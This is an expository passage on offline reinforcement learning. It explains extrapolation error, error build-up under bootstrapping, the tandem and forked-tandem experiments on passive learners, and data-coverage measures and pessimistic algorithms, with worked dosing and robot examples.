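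*Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by choosing the next action with one Q-function and taking its value from another, so that an error in the first does not automatically inflate the target. Van Hasselt and colleagues applied the idea to DQN and obtained more accurate values and better scores on several Atari games. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), their version only partly removes the bias. Double Q-learning also cannot supply an outcome missing from the records, so two networks trained on patients who did well on high doses may both predict 8.

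### How bootstrapping adds the errors up

In the two-dose example, the wrong value travels back one step, from the second state to admission. On longer trajectories it keeps travelling, and each step can add a new error. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, described this with an inequality:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

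Here $\zeta_k$ is the total error of the Q-value after round $k$, measured against the optimal value $Q^*$. The new error $\delta_k$ is the difference between the fit in round $k$ and a perfectly computed target. The rest of $\zeta_k$ is carried over from the previous round. Kumar and colleagues expected $\delta_k$ to be large for unobserved pairs, because training never directly reduces the error there.

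How large can the sum become? Suppose the maximum adds the same excess $b$ in every state and every round, and any inherited error is the same for all actions in a state. Suppose also that trajectories never end. If $B_N$ is the overestimate after $N$ rounds of bootstrapping, starting from $B_0 = 0$, then

$$B_N = \gamma\,(B_{N-1} + b) = b\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the overestimate is about $9.5b$ after 10 rounds and $63b$ after 100, and approaches $99b$. For 25 equally good actions with normal errors, $b$ is $1.97s$, so the limit is about $195s$. An error that looks negligible in a single decision can therefore grow much larger than the real differences between treatments.

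These assumptions are pessimistic, because errors that vary in sign from state to state partly cancel, and trajectories in many problems are short. A 24-hour stay in the sepsis records has six steps, five of which lead to another decision, so the overestimate at admission would be about $4.9b$. A lower discount factor also reduces the overestimate, with a limit of $9b$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, but it does so by giving less weight to distant outcomes, which in medicine often include survival.

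### Three causes of extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) made extrapolation error a central topic of the field. It attributed the error to a mismatch between the state-action pairs in the batch and those the current policy would visit, and named three related causes.

The high dose is an example of *absent data*. If the batch contains nothing close to a state-action pair, the estimated value of that pair can be arbitrarily wrong.

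*Model bias* can affect even pairs that appear in the batch. When outcomes are partly random, a few records may misrepresent the probabilities. Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients and the batch contains two patients who received it. There is a one-in-four chance that both recovered, which would make the treatment look certain to work. Among 25 such treatments, about six on average would look perfect, and an algorithm that takes the maximum would pick one of them. More records of the same treatments reduce this error, but no finite number is guaranteed to remove it.

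*Training mismatch* can remain even when the batch is large enough. The regression minimises the average squared error over the recorded tuples, so frequent pairs dominate. If 990 patients received a low dose and 10 received a high dose, a network too small to fit both groups will tend to fit the low dose, because an error of 1 on every low-dose patient adds as much to the total squared error as an error of almost 10 on every high-dose patient. If the learned policy then prefers the high dose, it relies on the less accurate value.

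Giving rare tuples more weight can reduce this mismatch, but Fujimoto and colleagues pointed out that it does nothing for a state-action pair with no tuples. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) repeats the point.

### The problem that the algorithm solves instead

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when a table stores the Q-values, with one entry per state-action pair, Q-learning on a batch converges to the optimal values of a different Markov decision process. They built this process from the batch as follows.

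1. Keep the original states and actions, and add one extra state in which everything ends.
2. For each recorded pair, set the probability of each next state, written $p_{\mathcal{D}}(s'|s,a)$, to its share of the recorded outcomes. If the batch shows an action four times in some state and it led to recovery three times, the probability of recovery is 3/4.
3. For each unobserved pair, move to the extra state with certainty and pay a reward equal to the value that the table held for that pair before training.

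The third step holds because Q-learning updates the entry for a state-action pair only when it draws a tuple for that pair. The entry for an unobserved pair therefore never changes from its initial value. The targets for other entries can still include that value, as if the unobserved action ended the episode and gave a reward of that amount.

In the two-dose example with only its three original tuples, the policy depends on the initial value of the high dose. If the table starts at 0, fluids get the value 5 and the policy chooses the drug. If it starts at 8, the algorithm computes that the best course is to give fluids and then the high dose, for 8 points that exist only in the table. Any initial value above 6 has this effect. Programmers often fill the table with random numbers before training, so the treatment could be chosen at random.

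Fujimoto and colleagues also gave an exact formula for the resulting error. Let $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$ be the true value of a pair under policy $\pi$ minus its value in the altered process. Then

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(p(s'|s,a) - p_{\mathcal{D}}(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(s',a')\Big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a')$$

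where $p$ holds the true probabilities. The first sum is the error that arises at this step because the batch misrepresents what happens next. The second is the error inherited from later steps. In world 1, with an initial value of 8, the high dose has $\epsilon = -10 - 8 = -18$, all of it from the first sum. Under the policy that goes on to the high dose, fluids also have $\epsilon = -18$, all of it inherited, since the batch shows correctly where fluids lead.

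If an action in a given state always has the same outcome, one record of that state-action pair is enough to learn its transition correctly. A policy that uses only recorded pairs then has no extrapolation error. This result led Fujimoto and colleagues to propose restricting the policy to actions like those in the batch. When outcomes are random, estimating even such a policy's values exactly may require infinitely many records.

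The theorem does not carry over directly to neural networks. In a table, the entry for an unobserved pair stays fixed, but a network's estimate for that pair can change whenever an update changes parameters the pair shares with others.

### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward. They used DDPG, then a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. DDPG cannot compare infinitely many forces one by one, so it trains a second network, the *actor*, to output actions that have a high value under the Q-function.

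In each experiment, one agent collected the data. A second agent, starting from its own random parameters, learned from that data without acting in the environment during training.

| Experiment | How the batch arose | Result for the agent that only learned |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A DDPG agent trained for 1 million steps, with noise drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5)$ added to its actions; the other agent then learned from all the stored transitions | Poor performance and highly unstable values |
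| Concurrent | Both agents trained together for 1 million steps on the same growing store; only one acted, with noise from $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$ | A large gap behind the acting agent in every trial; values diverged |
| Imitation | A trained expert collected 1 million transitions | Values diverged quickly; the agent failed to learn |

They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and used a discount factor of 0.99. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the policy's average score over ten episodes without noise. To check the Q-values, they took 100 state-action pairs from the stored data, ran the current policy from each pair to the end of the episode, and compared the returns with the estimated Q-values. In all three experiments, the agent that only learned from stored data did significantly worse than the agent that had collected it.

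The final buffer experiment used heavy noise to produce a wide variety of states and actions, but this did not prevent the failure. Even a million varied transitions leave gaps in a space of continuous states and several continuous forces, and an actor that searches for high values can find those gaps.

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from identical data. The acting agent's value estimates stayed stable, so neither DDPG nor the quality of the data can explain the failure on its own. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the difference in the agents' initial policies was enough to cause it. When the acting agent overrated an action, it could try that action and add the result to the shared data, but an action that only the other agent overrated might never appear there. Later researchers used paired agents to test this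 explanation more closely.

### Why expert records did not help

In the imitation experiment, every transition came from an expert. Fujimoto and colleagues trained 15 agents and kept the best five as experts. Yet the new agent soon began to take actions that the expert would not have taken, because its Q-function gave them higher values. Behavioural cloning did better than all the other methods in this test. It never compares the expert's action with alternatives, so it needs no values for them.

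A small example from their paper shows how optimal records can mislead. There are two states and two actions, A and B. Action A in state 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while B in state 2 gives no reward and leads back to state 1. Alternating between these actions is the best possible behaviour, and the batch contains only these two transitions. The learner estimates an action's value from recorded examples of that action in similar states. Each action has only one example, so the learner gives it the same value in both states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, A gets 5.26 and B gets 4.74.

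Both numbers are correct for the recorded pairs. But the policy now chooses A in both states, although A gives no reward in state 2. One record of A failing in state 2 would have corrected this, but an expert has no reason to choose A there.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Trained on expert data, the policy earned negative returns although its Q-values were large and positive. Enlarging the batch didn't fix this, which suggested to them that the cause was not ordinary overfitting. When they compared datasets, an unmodified off-policy method failed on near-optimal data but often did well on data from a random policy. They argued that when the recorded actions are random, no action lies outside the data.

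This doesn't mean that random data is generally better. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained DDPG successfully on 5,000 random steps, but only in two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm. In larger problems, random behaviour usually doesn't reach enough of the important states. The agent trained on their noisy final buffer also failed in Hopper. The learner needs records of good actions and of what happens after the actions it might mistake for good ones. A high average score in the batch guarantees only that some good actions were recorded.

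### When values grow without limit

The sum above levels off at $99b$, but in the Hopper experiments some value estimates diverged. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, traced such divergence to the way a neural network generalises. Suppose an update raises the value of a recorded pair by 1 to bring it closer to its target. Because the network's parameters are shared, the update may also raise the value of the best-rated next action by 1.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target then rises by 1.19, so the gap widens by 0.19. The next update is meant to close this gap but widens it again. Yue and colleagues called this *self-excitation*.

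They explained that the effect can be stronger far from the data because the usual kind of network behaves almost like a linear function there, so a small change near the recorded actions can become a large change at the edge of the permitted range. In their experiments, the policy's chosen actions always moved to that edge. In one run of a two-layer network, they applied the theory to updates 450 to 500 and predicted that the values would become infinite at update 605, where training did collapse. The analysis leaves out the slowly updated copy of the Q-network that practical algorithms use to steady their targets, so it applies less directly to those algorithms.

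Yue and colleagues then added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and the values remained stable without any rule to keep the policy near the recorded actions. So although missing actions make the values wrong, the size of the error depends on the network.

Stable values can still be wrong. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured the size of actions as a share of the largest possible size. Recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8, but the actions with the highest learned values were almost always at the limit, even with layer normalisation. The paper distinguishes gaps between recorded actions from the region beyond all of them. For a dose between two recorded doses, known values on both sides constrain the estimate. Beyond the largest recorded dose, there are no known values further out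 to constrain it, so an estimate that was rising at the edge of the data can keep rising.

### Errors that remain when nothing is missing

Recent work still accepts the 2019 account. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same sequence, in which the maximum selects an optimistic error and bootstrapping spreads it. It adds that in the offline setting, the selected action may also lie outside the data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to errors in valuing unfamiliar next actions, which accumulate over successive updates. *SMAC* (2026) adds that the inflated values can train the policy to choose the bad actions more often.

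However, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found that errors also accumulate when the data have no gaps. They built a "combination lock", a row of 256 to 4,096 states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the end. The batch covered states and actions uniformly, so missing data could not have caused the errors.

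One experiment compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it uses an estimated value. With the second version, the value at the start of a 4,096-state lock depends on a chain of about 64 estimates instead of 4,096. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Its performance also fell faster as the lock became longer. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

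Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern in four difficult simulated robot tasks, with batches of up to one billion transitions. They removed test goals that might have required the agent to go beyond the data. Even so, none of the four standard offline methods they tested solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Using longer stretches of recorded reward substantially improved results on many of the tasks. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks make the policy harder to learn, as well as the Q-values. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) identifies one reason, which is that the policy becomes less sensitive to information about its goal as the goal gets further away.

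Adding up longer stretches of recorded reward can undervalue a good action, because the total includes the results of whatever the behaviour policy did next. For the warehouse robot, a target that adds up two recorded steps would value the north aisle at −11, because the robot then took the slow ramp on that trip. The south aisle would get −9, so the learned policy would choose it and never find the 5-minute route. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which the learner counts rewards only up to a fixed number of steps and a large reward arrives just after the cut-off. The learner then prefers small immediate rewards, and increasing that later reward can make its loss arbitrarily large.

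## Why can the same data teach an active agent and not a passive one?

The same data can teach an active agent and not a passive one because the two agents make different errors, and the active agent collects data that correct its own errors but not necessarily the passive agent's. The concurrent Hopper experiment suggested this explanation. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on a much larger scale and tried to separate the causes.

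The idea came from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism moved the other in the same way, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked could use their sight to guide their movements, for example to place a paw, but the kittens that had been carried could not.

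### The tandem experiment

In the *tandem* experiment, two agents learn to play an Atari game, but only one chooses the actions. Both use Double DQN, which is DQN with double Q-learning, and their networks have the same architecture but different random starting weights.

1. The active agent plays and adds its transitions to a replay buffer, which keeps the latest million.
2. The program draws a mini-batch from the buffer.
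3. Both agents update their networks on this mini-batch, so they learn from the same data in the same order.
4. After every million steps, each agent plays for 500,000 steps to measure its score. The passive agent's games never enter the buffer.

A full run repeats this for 200 million steps. The passive agent has no more influence over its data than a batch learner has, though it is not strictly a batch learner because the buffer keeps changing.

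Fixed records can also lack the information needed to learn. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a policy fixed in advance can need exponentially more episodes to collect adequate data than a learner that chooses actions as it goes. In the tandem experiment, however, the active agent learns the game from the same transitions that the passive agent receives, so a shortage of information doesn't explain the passive agent's failure.

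Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally fell well short of the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same gap in simpler control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and with R2D2, a larger agent with memory. After 100 million steps, the two Atari agents rated different actions highest in over 75% of states on average. They gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but less similar values to other actions. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and these overestimates grew during training.

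The 75% figure is less dramatic than it looks. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single update typically changes a DQN agent's preferred action in about 10% of states. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after the agent's score had stopped improving. Since a successful agent often disagrees with its own recent policy, the evidence that the passive agent plays worse is its scores, not the disagreement alone.

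### Bootstrapping makes the errors larger

Overestimated targets were an obvious suspect. In Double DQN, the target for a recorded transition is

$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

In the learning target, the current network $Q$ selects the next action, and $\bar Q$, an older copy of $Q$, estimates that action's value. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced one or both of these networks in the passive agent's target with the active agent's.

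| Network that picks the next action | Network that values it | Passive agent's values, compared with the active agent's | Passive agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Too high | Far behind |
| Passive | Active | Excess almost gone | Slightly better |
| Active | Passive | Too low | Slightly better |
| Active | Active | No excess | Slightly better |

In the last row, both agents trained towards the same targets, and the active agent learned the game from them. The passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games, although its values were no longer too high. Ostrovski and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it.

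Two agents trained on identical targets can learn different policies because each target concerns only the recorded action. Suppose that in some state moving left is worth 10 and moving right is worth 7. The active agent estimates both values correctly and almost always moves left, so the records contain little about moving right. Both agents learn from the records that left is worth 10, but if the passive agent's network happens to estimate right at 11, the passive agent will move right.

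Another test supports this account. Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to copy the active network's values for every action in a recorded state, including actions the active agent had not taken. This greatly narrowed the gap between the two agents, and closed it in some games.

Poor targets can still harm a network's predictions on their own. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, adapted the tandem idea to agents learning simulated robot tasks online. They added a passive Q-network that only learned to match the main network's targets. When the main network was small, the passive network had larger errors on held-out transitions, whatever its own size. Enlarging the main network reduced these errors much more than enlarging the passive one. The test measured prediction errors, not scores, so it is compatible with the Atari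 result that good targets do not guarantee a good policy.

### More variety helps, more training does not

During training, the active agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and six possible actions, it tries any particular lower-rated action about once in 600 visits to a state. The passive agent's score, as a share of the active agent's, rose when Ostrovski and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ and fell when they lowered it. This share could rise without any gain for the passive agent, because more random actions also make the active agent play worse. But more random behaviour also helped the passive agent in a later test, in which the active agent had already finished learning.

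Randomness in the game itself made little difference. In one version of Atari, the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats the previous action. This makes outcomes less predictable, but there is no reason to expect it to add actions that the records lack.

Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether the passive agent needed more time with the data by giving it several updates for each update of the active agent, and it did worse. Switching to Adam, a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights), improved both agents but left the gap between them about the same.

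The gap between the active and passive agents also depended on the network's shape. In pole balancing and similar tasks, it was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that a wide network has less need to treat rare actions like common ones. The paper's appendix reverses both relations while saying that they match the main result. This is probably a slip, but it makes the finding less certain than the others.

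In another experiment, the passive agent shared some of the active agent's five network layers and trained only the rest. The more layers it shared, the better it played, and when it trained only the last layer, which is linear, it matched the active agent. This evidence is indirect, because the shared layers also carry over what the active agent has learned. But it suggests that the trouble arises when a flexible network learns from data with gaps, and that either the network or the gaps alone would do less harm.

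### A trained agent that loses its skill

In all of these tests, the two agents started from different random weights. The *forked tandem* removes that difference. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent in the ordinary way, for example for 50 million steps, and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. The copy therefore started with the same policy that was producing its data.

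Even so, the copy's score fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the copy instead trained on the last million transitions stored before the split, its score also fell, but more slowly. Those transitions covered more actions because they came from an agent that was still changing, whereas the frozen agent's endless stream of new data all came from one policy. The rapid policy changes that Schaul and colleagues measured would add to this variety, because an agent whose preferred actions keep changing tries many different actions.

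Q-learning could still have caused the failure, because its maximum favours overestimates. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore replaced it with plain regression, which uses no bootstrapping or maximum, and trained the copy to predict the returns that the frozen agent had actually obtained. The prediction error on the frozen agent's data fell as expected, but performance collapsed under a policy that took the action with the highest predicted return.

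The two-action example shows how both can happen. Suppose the frozen agent moves left in 99% of its visits to the state and right in 1%. A network that predicts 10 for left and 11 for right is correct for left and 4 too high for right. Its average error is only 0.04, but a policy that follows its predictions always moves right and loses 3 each time. It may then arrive in states that the frozen agent rarely visited, where the predictions are even less reliable.

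A network copied from a good player might have been a poor starting point for regression if it had become too specialised. Ostrovski and colleagues checked this by starting from random weights instead. The prediction error fell just as well, but the policy never scored better than random play.

Schaul and colleagues used the forked setting to look for the source of the instability. Their agent kept changing its preferred actions at a high rate even when the data was fixed, and even when it learned by regression on returns. The rate dropped sharply only when they restricted training to a linear layer. They think these changes partly explain why passive agents fail. An update on 32 transitions can alter the policy in a large share of states, and a passive agent never observes the consequences.

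### A little of the agent's own experience

If missing feedback is the problem, giving the passive agent some experience of its own should help. Ostrovski and colleagues let both agents play, stored their experience in separate buffers, and trained the passive agent on mini-batches drawn from both. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of that data came from the passive agent's own play, and disappeared when half did.

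*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a similar test on 55 Atari games. The active and passive agents shared one buffer and learned from the same mini-batches. The passive agent played about 10% of the episodes but still scored well below the active agent. Both findings can be true, because playing 10% of the episodes can help a passive agent substantially without closing the gap. The paper also points out that the two agents had exactly the same data, so the variety of the data cannot explain why one did better. The explanation has to involve how well the data match each agent's own policy.

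*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the tandem experiment to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model to predict what will happen next in its environment and trains its policy on that model's predictions. Across 31 game and simulated robot tasks, the study compared an active agent with a tandem agent and with a passive agent that had the active agent's complete final buffer from the start. Both agents that could not act commonly did worse than the active agent, although the one with the complete buffer sometimes learned faster at first.

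In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Places on its final route had occurred a median of 650 times in the buffer, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. These figures come from a single illustration, but they show how agents trained on the same data can end up in places where they have little data. Giving the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's prediction model at every training step nearly closed the gap between them in one hopping task but left a large gap in a four-legged walking task. Errors in the policy could therefore cause failure even when the models were identical.

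When Chen and colleagues used data from an active agent that sought out situations its model predicted poorly, instead of pursuing rewards, the passive agent did about as well as a policy that the active agent had trained on the same data. On two difficult tasks, however, agents trained on this data scored much lower than agents trained on reward-seeking data, because much of the exploratory data had little to do with the task. In several tasks, the passive agent also matched the active agent's score when about 10% of its training data came from its own experience and the rest from an ordinary reward-seeking agent.

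### Ordinary algorithms that did learn from Atari records

Before the tandem experiments, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained DQN agents on 60 Atari games and saved all of each agent's experience, about 50 million transitions. They then trained new agents on these records alone, with no rule to keep their policies close to the recorded actions.

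The table shows some of their results after up to five times as many updates as the original agents received. A score of 0% means random play, and 100% means the level of the fully trained DQN agent.

| Method trained on the records | Median score | Games in which it beat the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with its original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 of 60 |
| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 of 60 |
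| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 of 60 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 of 60 |

QR-DQN predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average. REM, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced, trains many Q-value estimates together by mixing them in random proportions.

The amount and variety of data may explain much of the difference from the tandem results. The agents in the table could draw on every stage of the original agent's training, from clumsy early play to skilled late play, while a tandem agent could draw only on the latest million transitions, which came from a narrower range of policies. In a test on five games, Agarwal and colleagues found that QR-DQN and REM roughly matched the original agent in most games when trained on a random 10% of the recorded trajectories, or about 5 million transitions. With 1%, or about 500,000, performance fell drastically. The tandem buffer is between these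 two sizes.

Ostrovski and colleagues also favour this explanation, but their test supports it only partly. They gave the passive agent a larger buffer while the active agent kept using the latest million transitions. The passive agent did somewhat better, but the larger buffer mostly delayed its decline. Lin and colleagues likewise found that larger buffers left most of the gap in the Atari games they tested, but helped in two simulated walking tasks.

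The two sets of experiments also compare different things. The tandem experiment pairs an algorithm with itself. The table has only one such pair, DQN with its original optimiser, which did worse in most games than the agent that had collected the data. The other rows compare an improved method with an older one, and part of the newer method's advantage may come from the improvement itself, since Adam helped active agents as well. When Ostrovski and colleagues used QR-DQN for the passive agent, it did significantly better than Double DQN in some games and worse in others.

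The choice of algorithm also mattered in simulated robot tasks. Fujimoto and colleagues had found that DDPG failed when trained on data stored by another DDPG agent. In a similar test by Agarwal and colleagues, TD3, a later algorithm, clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data.

Finally, Agarwal and colleagues reported each method's best score during training, which they found by having the agents play the game at regular intervals. They acknowledge that performance began to fall after a certain number of updates, and that a true batch learner could not use the game to decide when to stop. Their results show that good policies can arise during training on fixed records, but not that these policies stay good with further training or that anyone could recognise them from the records alone.

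### What the conjecture about fixed data establishes

Based on the forked experiments, Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is "unstable on (almost) any fixed data distribution". The conjecture applies to indefinite training without strong explicit regularisation (limits on what the network can learn) or other built-in assumptions. They expect that in most cases the agent will need some experience of its own.

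Their experiments show only that a Double DQN agent without such limits can lose a skill while it trains on data from a policy identical to its own starting policy, and that this can happen even without bootstrapping. Most of the detailed tests used only four Atari games, and the data came from agents that took few random actions. No theorem extends the result to every fixed batch. The conjecture does not apply to a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, where enough data on every pair removes extrapolation error.

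The good scores that Agarwal and colleagues report do not refute the conjecture, because a learner can reach a good policy and then get worse with further training. The later decline they describe fits the conjecture. A clear counterexample would be an unregularised network that continues to perform well however long it trains on a fixed batch.

Explicit regularisation can make a large difference. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (*DR3*, 2021) found that long training on a fixed batch can make a network represent successive state-action pairs increasingly alike, even while its average Q-values stay steady. Penalising this similarity made both REM and a pessimistic method more stable on 17 Atari games.

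*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) combined such a pessimistic method with larger networks and a layer that keeps their internal signals at a fixed size. It trained one policy for 40 Atari games on the first 20% of Agarwal and colleagues' data. The policy reached 77.8% of human performance, while the recorded play averaged 51%. The main experiments used a single random seed because they required so much computation, but they show that a policy can far outperform the play it learned from without any experience of its own, provided the algorithm limits what the network infers about actions missing from the records.

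## How much must the data cover?

A batch must contain the decisions of at least one good policy, each recorded often enough to judge it. It need not cover bad policies, provided the algorithm is pessimistic about actions with few or no records. The number of records needed depends on how much rarer the good policy's decisions are in the batch than they would be if that policy were acting. In some problems, the number is larger than anyone could collect.

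### A measure of coverage

Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that someone who follows policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Let $d_h^b(s,a)$ be the same probability under the behaviour policy. The *concentrability coefficient* of $\pi$ is the largest ratio between the two:

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a,h} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^b(s,a)}$$

where 0/0 counts as 0. If the behaviour policy is $\pi$ itself, the coefficient is 1. A coefficient of 50 means that some state-action pair is 50 times rarer in the data than it would be under $\pi$.

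In the two-dose example, where half the patients received the drug and half received fluids and the low dose, the coefficients are:

| Policy | Least covered pair | Probability under the policy | Probability in the batch | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | Admission, drug | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Fluids, then low dose | Second state, low dose | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Fluids, then high dose | Second state, high dose | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

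If clinicians had given the high dose to 1% of the patients in the second state, it would occur in 0.5% of trajectories and the last coefficient would be 200.

The measure is strict because it takes a maximum. A policy that uses an unobserved pair once in a million trajectories has an infinite coefficient, even if that pair hardly affects the policy's average return.

### Every policy or only one

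Older guarantees for fitted Q-iteration require a single finite $C$ that bounds the ratio for every policy at every step. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a simplified version. Under this condition, the shortfall from the best possible return is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of tuples is of the order of

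$$\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}$$

and the algorithm runs for enough rounds. Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of Q-functions that the regression can choose from, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is their number.

The guarantee also needs *completeness*: putting any function from $\mathcal{F}$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for $Q^*$ must give another function in $\mathcal{F}$. This is stronger than *realizability*, which only requires $\mathcal{F}$ to contain $Q^*$. Adding functions to $\mathcal{F}$ preserves realizability but can break completeness, so a more flexible regression may violate the assumption that a simpler one met.

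Covering every policy is a strong requirement. With 25 pairs of doses in a single state, at least one pair makes up 4% of the records or less, so the policy that always chooses it has a coefficient of at least 25. In the two-dose example, $C$ is infinite because some policies give the high dose. The guarantee is then vacuous, even in world 1, where the drug is the best treatment and half the patients received it.

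In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) use a choice between two actions to argue against the condition. If the good action makes up 99% of the records, finding it should be easy, and the coefficient for the policy that always takes it is 1.01. But $C$ must also cover the policy that always takes the bad action, which makes up only 1% of the records, so $C$ is 100. They add that over many steps, a few poor policies can make $C$ exponentially large.

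The alternative is to ask only for the coefficient of an optimal policy, written $C^*$. In the two-dose example, $C^*$ is 2 in world 1 and infinite in world 2.

### Why pessimism needs only one covered policy

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) explain the difference with an example that involves a single decision. The best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise.

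Suppose that 1,000 records contain the best action 976 times and 24 other actions once each. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the others gave a reward of 1 in its only trial. Even though the best action makes up almost the whole batch, a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will then choose one of those others and receive 0.25 less per decision, on average, than it would with the best action.

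The remedy is to pick the action with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which is its average recorded reward $\hat r(a)$ minus a penalty:

$$\hat r(a) - b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

$N(a)$ is the number of records of action $a$, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure we accept. For $\delta = 0.001$, the penalty is 2.33 after one record and 0.07 after 976. Subtracting it lowers the lucky action's estimate from 1 to −1.33 but the best action's only from 0.5 to 0.43, so the learner chooses the best action.

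For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalties are large enough that with probability at least $1-\delta$ no average is wrong by more than its penalty. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $a^*$ the best one, with true average rewards $r(\hat a)$ and $r(a^*)$. Then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - b(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2b(a^*)$$

The first and last steps hold because the penalties exceed the errors, and the middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower confidence bound. So the loss is at most $2b(a^*)$, or 0.15 in the example. This bound doesn't depend on the penalty of the chosen action, so good records of the bad actions are unnecessary. Since about $N/C^*$ of the $N$ records contain $a^*$, this bound shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$.

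The same argument works with any other action in place of $a^*$. If the best action is missing from the records, the learner still does almost as well as the best well-recorded action.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to several steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. It estimates the target for each state-action pair, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and takes the action with the highest result. If, with high probability, the penalties are at least as large as the errors in the estimated targets for all pairs, then with the same probability

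$$V^*(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The left side is the shortfall of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ when it starts from state $s_1$, and $H$ is the number of steps. The average on the right runs over trajectories of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so it excludes state-action pairs that $\pi^*$ never visits, however poorly the data cover them.

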